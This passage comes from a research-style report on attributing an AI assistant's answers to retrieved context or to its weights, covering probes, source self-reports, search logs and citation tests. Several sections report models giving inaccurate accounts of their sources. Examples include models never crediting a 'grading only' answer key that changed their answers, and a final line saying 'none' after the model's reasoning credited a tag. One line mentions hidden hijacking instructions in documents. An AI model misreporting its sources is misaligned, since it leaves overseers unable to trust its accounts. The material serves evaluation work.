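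In one test, they gave Llama-3.1-8B paragraphs that contained the right answer in an unrelated context. For example, a paragraph about the Paris metro contains the word "Paris" but doesn't say that Paris is the capital of France. A probe that detected only the presence of the answer would have classified nearly all of these cases as answered from context. The probe's accuracy was 72%, well below its usual level but above chance. The small neural network's accuracy fell to 54%, so it had probably relied much more on repeated words.

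Even these figures are hard to interpret, because Brink and colleagues did not check that the paragraphs were irrelevant. The word "Paris" anywhere in the input may make a model more likely to write it, so some of the probe's apparent mistakes may have been correct. For an overdetermined answer, the probe's output is much weaker evidence of reading than a score of 0.96 suggests.

Other methods do worse when the sources overlap. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested four methods that score each passage in the input, mostly by how much the answer's probability changes without it. They trained three models on a collection of cybersecurity texts, then gave them a mix of passages from that collection and passages they had not seen. The task was to tell from the scores which passages held knowledge already in the weights. The best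 method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

As with the removal test, a low score can mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model already knows its contents. The experiment is a little unfair to the methods, because Trinh and colleagues labelled each passage by the collection it came from, and a model may still read a passage that it saw in training.

### Wrong sources and wrong answers

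A probe may also help find errors. Brink and colleagues gave models some questions with an unrelated paragraph, so they had to answer from memory, and others that they had to answer from the paragraph. They then compared error rates when the probe indicated the right source and when it indicated the wrong one. Errors increased by up to about 70% when models appeared to rely on an unrelated paragraph, and by about 30% when they appeared to rely on memory but needed the paragraph.

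This link is expected, since an unrelated paragraph rarely contains the answer. Many errors also occurred when the source was right, because a model can misread a good page or recall a fact incorrectly. A developer could use the probe to choose which answers to recheck, but couldn't assume the rest were correct.

### Comparing internal states with and without a document

In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu and colleagues look at how a document changes a model's hidden states. They run the model twice on the same request, once with the document and once without it, and record the hidden state at the last token of the input. If the model saw the document in training, they reason, supplying it again should change the hidden states in a different way than supplying a new document would. For each layer they calculate

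$$\text{LTS}_\ell = \langle h_\ell^{c} - h_\ell^{0},\; v_\ell \rangle$$

where $h_\ell^{c}$ is the state with the document, $h_\ell^{0}$ is the state without it, and $v_\ell$ is the direction in which this difference varies most across 100 sample documents. The angle brackets stand for multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. LTS (latent trajectory shift) therefore measures how far the document moves the hidden state in that direction. A simple classifier then uses the values from 10 to 23 layers, depending on the model, to predict whether the document was in the training data.

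The main test used 250 short Wikipedia passages per model from the WikiMIA collection, half of them old enough that they were probably in the training data and half newer. Yu and colleagues measured success by AUC, the chance that a random passage from the first group gets a higher score than a random one from the second. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Standard likelihood methods, which use the probability a model assigns to the text, scored 0.55 to 0.60.

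Much of the advantage of Yu and colleagues' method over the likelihood methods comes from using hidden states at all, and comparing two runs adds less. They also trained a classifier on the final hidden states for the passage alone, with no second run. It averaged 0.76, compared with 0.84 for their method, but did better than their method on both Llama models.

The method can at most detect whether a document was probably in the training data. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this does not establish the source of any single answer. Even if a page was in the training data, the model's answer may come from the copy in its context, and a fact on a new page may also have appeared in other training text.

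It is doubtful whether the method even detects training data. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* that a program can separate WikiMIA's old and new passages without access to any language model. A classifier that only counted words identified 94.7% of the old passages while mistaking 5% of the new ones for old. Articles about recent events mention recent years and names, and a model's hidden states surely reflect those words too.

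The date of the newer passages is also uncertain. Yu and colleagues say they date from after February 2018, while Das and colleagues give January 2023. The nine models came out in 2024, so if the earlier date is right, most of the supposedly unseen passages were probably in their training data too, and the classifier must have been detecting something else.

Yu and colleagues checked whether topic could explain their result. When they replaced the newer passages with ones closer in subject to the old passages, the AUC changed by no more than 0.06 in three models, but the replacements were still newer than the old passages. They also tested three models on BookMIA, a collection of older and newer books, and got AUCs of 0.84, 0.91 and 0.97, compared with 0.91 for the word-counting classifier.

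On a third collection, MIMIR, the method did no better than chance. Yu and colleagues attribute this to its two groups of documents, which they describe as coming from different sources. That explanation is weak, because such a difference should normally make the groups easier to separate. The result fits at least as well with the method having detected dates and vocabulary all along. Subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct for mismatched groups, because *OLMo-Detect* (2026) found that the mismatch could either raise or lower the AUC. It affected every unsupervised detection method tested, by as much as 0.42.

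A fairer test would compare passages from a model's published training data with passages that the developer had set aside at random. To identify the source of an answer, researchers would also need cases in which they had forced the model either to read the answer or to recall it, as AttriWiki does.

### Who can use these methods

All these experiments used open models, whose weights anyone can download, and most of the models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Companies that sell access to closed models return text and sometimes probabilities, but not hidden states. In the example of Claude Shannon's birthplace, an outside evaluator cannot apply a probe to the word "Petoskey", but Anthropic could, and so could an auditor it gave access to.

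Money and computing time would not be much of an obstacle for models of the size tested. Adding a third model to AttriWiki cost Brink and colleagues $2.33 in GPT-4o-mini fees, and they put the computing at about ten hours on one graphics processor per model. A trained probe adds almost no computation to an answer because it uses hidden states that the model computes anyway, while Yu and colleagues' method needs a second run without the document. With either method, a developer would have to train a new classifier for each model and probably again after each update.

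Using this method on a commercial assistant would raise other problems. AttriWiki works on single names, and Brink and colleagues report that it works poorly on more natural answers that contain no clear name to examine. An assistant may also write several paragraphs that combine five web pages with its own knowledge, after long reasoning that has already restated the facts. When it writes "Petoskey" in the answer, it may be copying the word from that reasoning, and a probe that detects copying would classify the word as coming from context even if it first came from the model's weights.

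Unlike the researchers described here, developers can search their own training data. They could pick facts that were certainly absent, or remove some before training, and check a probe against answers whose source they know. They could also compare the probe's output with the assistant's own account of its sources. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) studies such accounts by altering a model's stored internal states.

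## Asking the assistant where its answer came from

Outside evaluators can't read a commercial assistant's hidden states, but they can ask it whether it looked an answer up or already knew it. The reply is a *source report*, the assistant's own statement of where its answer came from. Any user can easily request one, but the model generates it in the same way as any other text, so it may be wrong. It is useful evidence only if such reports are usually right when someone checks them.

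### Checking source reports by re-running the model

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) checked source reports with a version of the removal test. The researchers gave a model a question with a user's tentatively suggested answer, and told it to end its reply with a line naming any supplied information that its answer depended on, or "none" if it had used only its own knowledge. They also asked the question four times without the suggestion.

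A suggestion counted as *influential* if the model adopted it and at most one of the four re-runs gave the same answer. It counted as *non-influential* if at least three re-runs gave that answer, or if the model had not adopted the suggestion. The researchers excluded cases where the model adopted the suggestion and exactly two re-runs matched it.

One question asks which character Patrick Duffy played in *Dallas*. The user suggested J.R. Ewing and the model gave that answer, but all four re-runs gave Bobby Ewing. The suggestion influenced the answer, so the correct source report is the user's suggestion. In another case, a user suggested that a game of Monopoly has 32 houses and the model agreed. All four re-runs also gave 32, so the correct source report is "none".

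Like any removal test, this one measures only whether the answer depends on what was removed, so "none" counts as correct in the Monopoly case even if the model copied "32" from the user.

Most suggestions are non-influential, so a model could be right most of the time by always writing "none". To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues used *balanced accuracy*, which gives equal weight to the two kinds of case. If $c_I$ is the share of influential suggestions that the model credits and $c_N$ is the share of non-influential ones that it credits, then

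$$\text{BA} = \frac{c_I + (1 - c_N)}{2}$$

Suppose a model credits 20 of 100 influential suggestions and 90 of 900 non-influential ones. It is right in 83% of the 1,000 cases, but its balanced accuracy is (0.20 + 0.90)/2 = 0.55. A model that always writes "none" would be right in 90% of cases and have a balanced accuracy of 0.50, the same as guessing.

### How commercial models did

Zhou and colleagues tested eleven commercial models on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. They asked each question once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. The table shows six of the models.

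| Model | Credited influential suggestions | Credited non-influential suggestions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Nine of the eleven models credited only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that had changed their answers. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 mini credited more, but also credited many suggestions that had not changed their answers.

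A report of "none" from most of these models is therefore very weak evidence that no suggestion influenced the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 failed to credit 90% of influential suggestions, compared with 98% for the other models. Its positive reports were also unreliable. Suggestions changed its answer in only 126 of about 3,400 replies, and it credited about 13 of those suggestions. It also falsely credited a suggestion in 2% of the other replies, which adds roughly 65 wrong reports.

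The wording of the request may explain some of the failures. A model that considers a suggestion, reasons its way to accepting it and then reports using its own knowledge may be interpreting "depends on" differently from the researchers. They tried a stricter instruction on three open models, telling them to name only information without which they would have answered differently. This helped Qwen3-8B slightly but didn't help the other two. Qwen3-8B still credited only about one in five influential suggestions. The researchers did not try the instruction on the commercial models.

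These results also concern user suggestions, and models can behave differently with retrieved text. On the 1,708 questions, untrained Qwen3-8B credited 6% of influential user suggestions. But when it read passages written to argue for a wrong answer, it credited 98% of the influential ones and 65% of those that made no difference. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model that fails to credit a user's influence will also fail to credit a web page's. The passage test did not include the commercial models.

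Eight of the commercial models were tested with notes in the system prompt. When the note was an answer key marked "for grading only", GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini never credited it, although it changed their answers in 8 and 14 cases, respectively. The label may have led them not to mention the note. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited the key in 92% of the 40 cases where it affected its answer, and in none of the others. But when a neutral note supplied the answer, Gemini credited it almost every time, whether or not the note affected its answer. The reliability of a single model's source reports can therefore depend on how the hidden text is worded.

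### Training models to report their sources

Zhou and colleagues also used the re-runs to train models, in a method they call CREDIT. They took a model's own replies, kept the reasoning and the answer, and rewrote the final line to match what the re-runs had shown. If the information had influenced the answer, the new line named it and added "I would not have given this answer without it". Otherwise, the line read "none". They then trained the model on the corrected replies, which covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI.

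The table gives balanced accuracy on user suggestions for the four open models they trained. The first two columns of scores come from a separate test of 105 questions, and the last two from the 1,708 questions used for the commercial models.

| Model | Before training | After training | After, 1,708 questions | After, only answers that agree with the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
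| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

All four did better than the best commercial model on the same questions. When the researchers shuffled the final lines among the training replies, Qwen3-8B scored only 0.50, so learning the format was not enough.

However, a simple rule that credits the user's suggestion whenever the answer matches it gets much of the same result. It would score between 0.76 and 0.89 for the three models built on Qwen, because a model that gives a wrong suggested answer has usually taken it from the user. The rule is useless when every answer matches the suggestion, as in the last column, where it would score 0.50. An evaluator most needs a source report in those cases, and the trained models' scores of 0.69 to 0.75 are a fairer measure of what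 they learned.

A trained model may also base its report on the question rather than on how it reached its answer. A classifier that saw only the question and the suggested answer predicted whether the suggestion had influenced the model with an AUC of 0.78, perhaps because models are easier to sway on obscure questions. Adding the model's report raised the AUC to 0.87. Zhou and colleagues claim only that the reports became more accurate, not that the models can introspect.

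There is some evidence that a model can explain itself better than another model can. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether removing a hint would change its answer to a multiple-choice question. Before training, Qwen predicted a change 8.6% of the time, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half of the answers would change. Training raised its macro-F1 score from 44.4 to 87.0 out of 100. Llama-3.1-8B, trained to make the same predictions about Qwen, reached 70.5.

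A model that can detect an influence doesn't necessarily mention it to the user. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning, its reasoning scored 0.74, but the final line of its answer still scored 0.50. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, found a similar gap. They inserted words into questions and trained models to predict which insertions would change their decisions. The models learned this but still failed to mention those words when explaining their decisions.

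Cheah and colleagues rewarded models for mentioning inserted text if and only if it had changed the decision. The correlation between the text's influence and the models' mention of it rose from near zero to up to 0.664. The skill transferred to new sets of questions, but it transferred only weakly, if at all, between the two types of inserted text, which were random words and phrases expressing the user's opinion.

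CREDIT had similar trouble with unfamiliar kinds of information. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose only from 0.62 to 0.63 on notes in the system prompt, which were not part of its training. A version trained on user suggestions alone got worse at reporting tool outputs, falling from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to credit either the user or nothing. When a prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information, the CREDIT models scored between 0.75 and 0.79, but the two Qwen models credited another AI's answer in only 8% to 9% of the cases where it was influential. A real assistant's input often mixes several kinds of information, so the scores on single suggestions might understate how much these failures matter.

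Trained models also made plain mistakes. After CREDIT training, Qwen3-8B gave wrong reports in both the *Dallas* and Monopoly examples. It wrote "none" after adopting the answer J.R. Ewing, and it wrongly reported that it would not have answered 32 without the user. In another case, a tag attached to the question falsely named Fidel Castro as the leader whom Ramon Mercader assassinated. The model's reasoning ended with a draft report that correctly credited the tag, but its final line read "none".

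An evaluator who can re-run the model without the information should do that instead of relying on the model's report. A single extra run matched the labels from four runs with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97. That figure is somewhat inflated because the single run was one of the four.

### What a source report draws on

The re-runs show how often reports are wrong, but not how a model produces them. *Context or Knowledge* tests three explanations. When asked about the source, the model may look at the document again, check whether it already knows the answer, or use a trace left by the processing that produced the answer.

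Such a trace could be in the *key-value cache*. As a model processes text, it stores two lists of numbers, a *key* and a *value*, for every token at every layer, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. When attention processes a later token, the keys determine how much it draws from each earlier token's value. Keys and values depend on the earlier text as well as on the token itself, so the words "What is the capital of France?" leave different ones after a sentence about Paris than after a sentence about snow.

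The researchers gave four open models (7 to 32 billion parameters) a one-sentence document and a question about a well-known fact. They told the models to use the document if it was relevant, even if it was false, and otherwise to answer from their own knowledge. After each answer, the model had to name its source by choosing "context" for the document or "knowledge" for what it already knew.

In the first experiment, a model read that the capital of France was Tokyo and answered "Tokyo". The researchers then replaced the cached keys and values for the document with those for a sentence about Canada, but kept those for the question and answer. The model still reported "context" as the source of its answer, even though it could quote the new sentence. In the reverse experiment, a model answered "Paris" from memory, and the researchers then inserted a document stating that Paris was the capital.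 The model still reported "knowledge". These edits changed none of the reports in any of the four models, so the models were not simply re-reading the document.

The second experiment used pairs of runs with the same question and the same answer, "Paris". In one run, a document stated the answer, and the model reported "context". In the other, the document was irrelevant, such as a sentence about melting snow, and the model reported "knowledge". The researchers copied the keys and values for the question and answer from one run into the other and asked again where the answer came from. Every time, all four models gave the report from the run the keys and values came from. With longer Wikipedia paragraphs, they did so in 97.2% to 100% of cases. Because the answer was the same in both runs, the model can't have been deciding only by whether it knew the answer.

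The researchers could also change the reports without copying a whole cache. In the two smaller models, they computed the average difference between the values stored after a supporting document and those stored after an irrelevant one. Adding or subtracting a large enough multiple of this difference reversed at least 98.9% of reports, while random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. Making the same kind of change while the model was still answering caused it to switch sources in 51% to 85% of answers, even though the instructions favoured the original source. The information behind the report therefore overlaps with whatever helps the model choose a source.

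Other experiments support the idea that models use earlier internal states. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B to pick a topic, such as a food, and sometimes wrote the first few words of its reply themselves. The model could often detect this, but the researchers could reverse its verdict by altering the cache for the user's message, even after the model had finished its reply. The model seems to compare its reply with a plan it stored while reading the request.

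*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related test in which researchers put an out-of-place word in Claude's reply. Claude normally said the word was unintentional. When the researchers also added a representation of the word to Claude's earlier internal states, Claude said it had intended the word. This report was false, but it did reflect what was in Claude's internal states.

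### Why reports can draw on a real trace and still be wrong

The cache transplants also caused false reports. After a transplant, a model that had read only about snow and had answered "Paris" from memory said that the answer came from the document. Its report matched the stored trace, which came from another run. This is good evidence of how the model produces such reports, but it doesn't show how often ordinary reports are right.

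*Context or Knowledge* does not claim that source reports are reliable in general. Its experiment could not have measured how reliable they are, because the researchers kept only runs in which the model had already given the expected answer and the expected report. They needed this filter to tell whether an edit had changed the report, but it also removed the model's ordinary mistakes.

Even so, Qwen3-8B passed the filter at least 92% of the time in that experiment, while the same model, before training, scored no better than guessing on user suggestions in Zhou and colleagues' test. The results differ partly because the two tests count different reports as correct when an answer is overdetermined. If a document says that Paris is the capital of France, *Context or Knowledge* counts "context" as the correct report. Under the removal test, the correct report is "none" because the document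 made no difference to the answer.

The researchers leave open the possibility that the trace may record only that a relevant document was available. A model relying on such a trace would credit every document that contained the answer, which would explain why untrained Qwen3-8B credited so many passages it didn't need. It would also fit the errors that remained after CREDIT training. In 48 of the 50 false credits that annotators examined, the model would have given the same answer without the information it credited.

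Availability doesn't explain why models fail to credit user suggestions that did change their answers. The task in *Context or Knowledge* was much easier in this respect. The instructions specified when to use the document, so a model that detected whether the document was relevant could work out the expected report. The model also had to choose between two words, and Qwen answered with its reasoning mode off.

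In Zhou and colleagues' test, Qwen3-8B reasoned at length before answering, often arguing for the user's suggestion and concluding that it was correct. By the time the model reported where its answer came from, its most recent trace may have been of its own argument, which could make the answer look like its own knowledge. Neither group tested this explanation directly. Running the cache experiment on user suggestions, with reasoning on and no filter, would be a good test.

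### Asking later in a conversation

In these tests, the model reported its source in the same reply or right after, but an evaluator may want to ask about an answer from much earlier in a conversation. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) uses a task from human psychology to study how delay affects such reports. *Reality monitoring* is the ability to tell whether a memory came from outside or from one's own imagination.

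Six open models were given pairs of words. In some pairs, the model saw both words and had to repeat the second. In others, it saw only the first and had to make up the second. When asked at once about the source of each word, every model recognised all the words it had made up. The models did worse on supplied words, partly because they sometimes failed to copy them.

In a second experiment, the models went through 10 or 20 pairs before being asked about sources. They now identified only 47.6% of their own words correctly, compared with 66.4% of the supplied ones. Without feedback on their answers, the figures were 38.5% and 76.3%.

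The higher score for supplied words mostly reflects a habit of answering "supplied" when unsure. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, was about 0.57 without feedback. With feedback, the models got about 57% of each kind right, so feedback hardly changed the average and mostly changed which answer they favoured. One model, Gemma 3 12B, began to get the sources systematically backwards. Llama 3.3 70B was much better than the others at telling the sources apart, so the decline with delay is not the same for every model.

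The models' stated confidence did not help identify mistakes. After the delay, it depended mainly on the model and was almost unrelated to whether the answer was correct. With feedback and the shorter list, Llama 3.3 70B became more accurate, but it tended to be more confident when it was wrong.

Ranjan and colleagues tested whether models remembered who had produced a word, which is a different task from telling a fact in the weights from one on a web page. They did not test retrieved documents or tool outputs, and their models are well behind the best current ones. Still, an evaluator who wants a model to report where its answer came from should ask with the original question or immediately after the answer, rather than in a new chat, which contains no trace of how the model produced that answer.

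## What search logs and citations show

A *search log* is the provider's record of the queries, results and pages opened while an assistant was producing an answer. Evaluators can use it instead of relying on the assistant's own account, but they see only what the provider chooses to record and release.

### What a complete log would contain

A complete log would contain the queries, the results, the pages opened, the exact text passed to the model and the citations in the answer. The text passed to the model is the most useful of these for tracing a fact. In the Claude Shannon example, it would show whether the page text Claude received mentioned Petoskey. If it didn't, the birthplace must have come from the weights or another part of the input. If it did, Claude could have either read the name or recalled it.

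The table shows what API callers can get from the current search tools, according to the developer documentation.

| Part of the log | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Results | Addresses, on request | Address, title and age | Not in the sample response |
| Pages opened | Yes, with reasoning models | Separate page-reading tool | Separate page-reading tool |
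| Text passed to the model | Not shown | Encrypted | Not shown |
| Citations | Address, title and position | Address, title and up to 150 characters | Address, title and position |

A caller can partly get around Anthropic's encryption by sending the encrypted text back with a follow-up question, because Anthropic then decrypts the text and puts it into Claude's input again. The question can ask Claude to quote the sentence that gives the birthplace, and the caller can look for that sentence on the live page. Claude might be reciting Wikipedia from memory, so this works better for pages too recent or obscure to be in its training data.

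The caller's settings can also make a log incomplete. OpenAI returns the list of sources only if the caller requests it. Anthropic has a setting that leaves out search results once Claude's filtering code has processed them. Anyone who analyses responses that someone else collected needs to know which settings were used.

In Anthropic's log format, a failed search returns an error code, and a search with no matches returns an empty list. An evaluator who counts only result pages would mistake both for cases where Claude never searched.

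The input token count is another clue. In the Shannon example it is 6,039, far more than a question about a birth date would use. The count includes search results and probably the tool's instructions, so a high count can show that the model received a lot of text the evaluator didn't write, but not what that text was.

Developers who build their own assistants can record much more. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has draft conventions for AI systems. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a *span*, the record of one operation, for each model call, retrieval and tool use. A retrieval span has fields for the query and the retrieved documents, and a model-call span has fields for the system prompt and the full input. These fields would cover most of a complete log.

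All of those fields are optional, and the conventions recommend against recording instructions, inputs and outputs by default because they are often large and may contain private information. A default log would show that a retrieval took place, but not the query or the results. Even when a developer records the retrieved documents, the conventions specify only an identifier and a relevance score for each. To know what text the model received, the developer also has to record the model's input.

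The conventions also can't make a provider reveal anything. If a search runs on OpenAI's servers, a developer's software can record only what OpenAI sends back.

### What an empty log means

The largest study of these logs so far is *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025). It covers 13,929 answers from March and April 2025, collected by LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same question. The answers came from 11 search-enabled models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, all now well out of date.

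The researchers were mainly interested in whether AI companies give websites credit. They measured an *attribution gap*, the number of different pages in an answer's log minus the number it cited. But their figures also show how hard it is to interpret a log:

- 15.6% of all answers had no page visit in the log. The share was 34% for Google's Gemini models and 24% for OpenAI's GPT-4o models.
- 30% of all answers had no citation, including 92% of Gemini's and 25% of GPT-4o's.
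- 7% of GPT-4o's citations were to pages that did not appear in the log.

An empty search log can mean that the model answered without searching, or that it searched and the provider didn't disclose the search. The answer is evidence of parametric knowledge only if the model didn't search and the fact wasn't in hidden context.

For GPT-4o, undisclosed searches seem more likely. The study's GPT-4o models appear to be the specialised search models from OpenAI's older interface. According to OpenAI's current documentation, these models always retrieve something before answering. The interface returns citations but no full list of sources, so a log reconstructed from its responses would contain little more than the cited pages, and would be empty for an answer without citations.

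The researchers suspected that OpenAI was leaving uncited pages out of the logs, because ChatGPT itself showed far more visits when they tried it. The figures fit this explanation well. 24% of GPT-4o answers had no logged visit and 25% had no citation, and the logged and cited pages matched almost perfectly. If the older interface already left out uncited pages in early 2025, GPT-4o may have searched for every one of these answers.

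The 7% of citations missing from the log are harder to explain. OpenAI may have left those pages out, or the model may have written the addresses from memory. A citation to a real page therefore doesn't prove that the model visited it.

Gemini's empty logs are more likely to mean that no search took place, because the model decides whether to search. But the 92% of answers without citations may largely reflect how Google formats responses. In one format, probably the one in use at the time, Google lists sources separately from the answer and indicates which part of the text each one supports. The researchers defined a citation as a reference in the text itself. If they applied this strictly, they would have counted a Gemini answer as having no citations even if Google had listed a source for every sentence.

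### Newer evidence on missing searches

Kale's paired test from November 2025 gives newer figures, although it covers only two models and simple factual questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no logged search for 176 of its 783 answers about older facts, or 22%. That is close to GPT-4o's 24%, but Haiku's empty logs probably do mean that it didn't search.

Kale found that neither model correctly answered any question about changes after the models' cutoffs without a logged search, in 36 such answers from GPT-5-mini and 26 from Haiku. If the providers had been hiding many searches, some of these answers should have been correct.

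The size of this effect is easy to estimate. GPT-5-mini was right about 78% of the time when its log did show a search. Suppose that one in ten of its empty logs hid a search that was just as likely to succeed. Each answer with an empty log would then have a 7.8% chance of being right, and the chance that all 36 were wrong would be

$$(1 - 0.078)^{36} \approx 0.05$$

So hidden searches probably accounted for less than a tenth of GPT-5-mini's empty logs. An evaluator can check any provider's logs this way by asking about recent facts and counting the right answers with no logged search. The facts also have to be missing from the system prompt, or a right answer could come from there.

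*ChatGPT-interpreted vs Raw*, a small independent test, reports consistent search behaviour across three complete runs in OpenAI's newer interface. The logs showed no searches for fixed facts or simple arithmetic, and a search every time for live data and research questions. In the part of the test that relied on the model's own account of what it had retrieved, the tester could not observe whether the model had searched.

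### What follows if logs may be incomplete

Even an incomplete log limits what could have happened. Suppose an evaluator collects 1,000 answers and 240 of them have empty logs. If the logs are complete, the assistant searched for exactly 760 answers, or 76%. If the logs may omit searches but never invent them, it searched for at least 760 and possibly for all 1,000. Writing *n* for the number of answers, *E* for the number with empty logs and *s* for the share that involved a search, the limits are

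$$1 - \frac{E}{n} \leq s \leq 1$$

Collecting more answers doesn't narrow the range of 76% to 100%, because the uncertainty comes from how much the provider discloses. To narrow the range, the evaluator needs a second source of information.

API callers can check the search logs against their bill, because all three companies charge for searches. Suppose the logs for 1,000 answers list 1,900 searches, spread over 760 of the answers, but the provider charges for 1,960. The 60 unlogged searches could belong to at most 60 of the answers with empty logs, so the assistant searched for between 76% and 82% of the answers.

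Checking a search count against the provider's bill works only if the bill is complete and the evaluator and provider count searches the same way. Anthropic doesn't charge for searches that fail, and Google charges for each query on its newer models but for each prompt on its older ones.

These limits don't apply to the share of answers that *depended* on a search, because the assistant might have been able to give all 760 answers with logged searches from its weights. In Kale's test, nearly half of Haiku's right answers after a search were ones it had also given closed-book. Measuring dependence requires a paired test, which asks the same questions with search on and off. If 310 of the 1,000 answers change when search is off, search made a difference to about 31% of them, minus those that would have changed by chance.

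This comparison doesn't need a log. Logs are more useful for other purposes, since an evaluator can use them to identify which pages to examine or block and to check whether an agent found leaked test answers. A log may also be the only evidence about a stored conversation with a model that is no longer available.

### Why a citation is weak evidence of use

An uncited page in the log may have influenced the answer, or it may have been useless. Perplexity's Sonar models had a median of ten pages per log and a median attribution gap of five. The researchers treated every logged page as relevant, assuming the provider had already removed irrelevant ones. That assumption is doubtful as a general rule, since Anthropic warns that much of what its basic search tool loads can be irrelevant. And if two pages contain the same fact, citing both adds little.

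How many pages an answer cites also depends heavily on how the developer set up the product. In a comparison of models on the same questions, each extra page visited came with 0.19 to 0.45 extra citations, depending on the model. Most of this variation was between versions from the same company. A longer list of citations may therefore result from a different setting rather than closer reading.

A system may also add citations in a separate step after it finishes the answer. Wallat and colleagues describe systems that write an answer and then search for documents to support it. Other systems read documents before answering but search again for the ones they cite. In both designs, the citations can't show what the model relied on, even if every cited page supports the answer.

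A model that writes its own citations while answering might credit the sources it used. Command R+, the model in the experiment, works this way, but its standard prompt separates answering from citing. The model first predicts which documents are relevant and which it should cite, then writes the answer without citations, and finally writes it again with them. By that last step, it may only need to match phrases in the finished answer to the documents, which would explain why planted phrases attracted so many citations.

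Another condition in the experiment supports this explanation. The researchers planted phrases in documents that Command R+ had already cited for something else in the same answer. The model cited these documents for the planted phrase in 55% of the scored cases, close to the 57% for relevant documents it had not already cited.

Wallat and colleagues propose two checks for whether a citation reflects what the model used. Changing the relevant information in the cited document should change the answer or how the model reaches it, and adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation. Their experiment used the second check. The first is much like planting a contradiction, and it gives an evaluator more evidence about where the answer came from. If someone changes Shannon's birthplace on a page from Petoskey to Lansing, and Claude still answers "Petoskey" and cites that page, the citation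 is wrong and the answer probably came from elsewhere.

### Finding influential passages by removing them

An evaluator can work out which passages an answer depended on instead of asking the model to cite its sources. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) call this *contributive* attribution and distinguish it from *corroborative* attribution, which finds passages that support the answer.

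Their method, ContextCite, extends the removal test to many passages at once:

1. It divides the supplied text into *d* passages, usually single sentences.
2. It makes a series of shortened texts, each with a random selection of the passages removed.
3. For each shortened text, it measures the probability that the model would give its original answer.
4. It fits a simple formula that predicts this probability from which passages are present.

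The formula is

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)} \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if passage *i* is present and 0 if it is missing, and $f(v)$ is the probability of the original answer. The left side, called the log-odds, converts a probability into a number that can take any value. The weight $w_i$ is the passage's score. A high score means that the answer becomes much less likely without the passage. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences.

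This keeps the number of runs low. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica using a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite found the two sentences mainly responsible for the answer in 32 runs, each on a shortened text, whereas removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98 runs. Across three sets of questions and summaries, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite with 32 runs did at least as well as the alternatives they tested, including attention weights and removing one sentence at a time.

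Removing random groups of passages also helps with redundant pages, which can mislead a tester who removes one page at a time. Suppose two pages contain the same fact. The model gives the right answer with a probability of 98% if it is given at least one of the pages and 12% if it is given neither, which are log-odds of about 4 and −2. Removing either page alone changes nothing, so each appears useless. But averaged over all four combinations of pages, the log-odds are 4 when the first page is present and 1 when it is missing, because half of the combinations without it also lack the second page. The first page's score is the difference, about 3, and the second page gets the same score.

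Removal tests can't show whether an answer came from a retrieved page or from the model's weights. If the model would answer "Paris" even without the passages, every passage scores close to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues take the lack of any high-scoring passage as a sign that the model used what it had learned in training, but it shows only that the model didn't need the passages.

ContextCite works best when a passage causes a response that the model could not have produced from its weights alone. When the researchers hid instructions in a document to hijack the model's answer, ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential passage more than 95% of the time.

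ContextCite is hard to use on a commercial search tool because it needs the exact text the model received and the probability of a fixed answer. OpenAI can return probabilities for the words a model writes, but the model may write different words when it runs again on a shortened text. An evaluator could instead run each shortened text many times and count how often the same answer comes back. Running 32 texts 20 times each would take 640 runs per question.

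Anthropic's *Search results* describes how callers can give Claude their own passages, which it cites the same way it cites web pages. An evaluator who does this knows exactly what the passages contain and can remove any of them, but has to do the searching. This method shows how Claude uses the passages, but it doesn't test Anthropic's own search tool.

A cruder test does work with the companies' own search tools, because OpenAI and Anthropic both let callers block particular websites. An evaluator could block Wikipedia, ask about Shannon again and see whether Claude still answers "Petoskey". If the answer disappears over repeated runs, it probably depended on Wikipedia. If it stays, it may have come from training or from another site.

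### Watching for visits to a page

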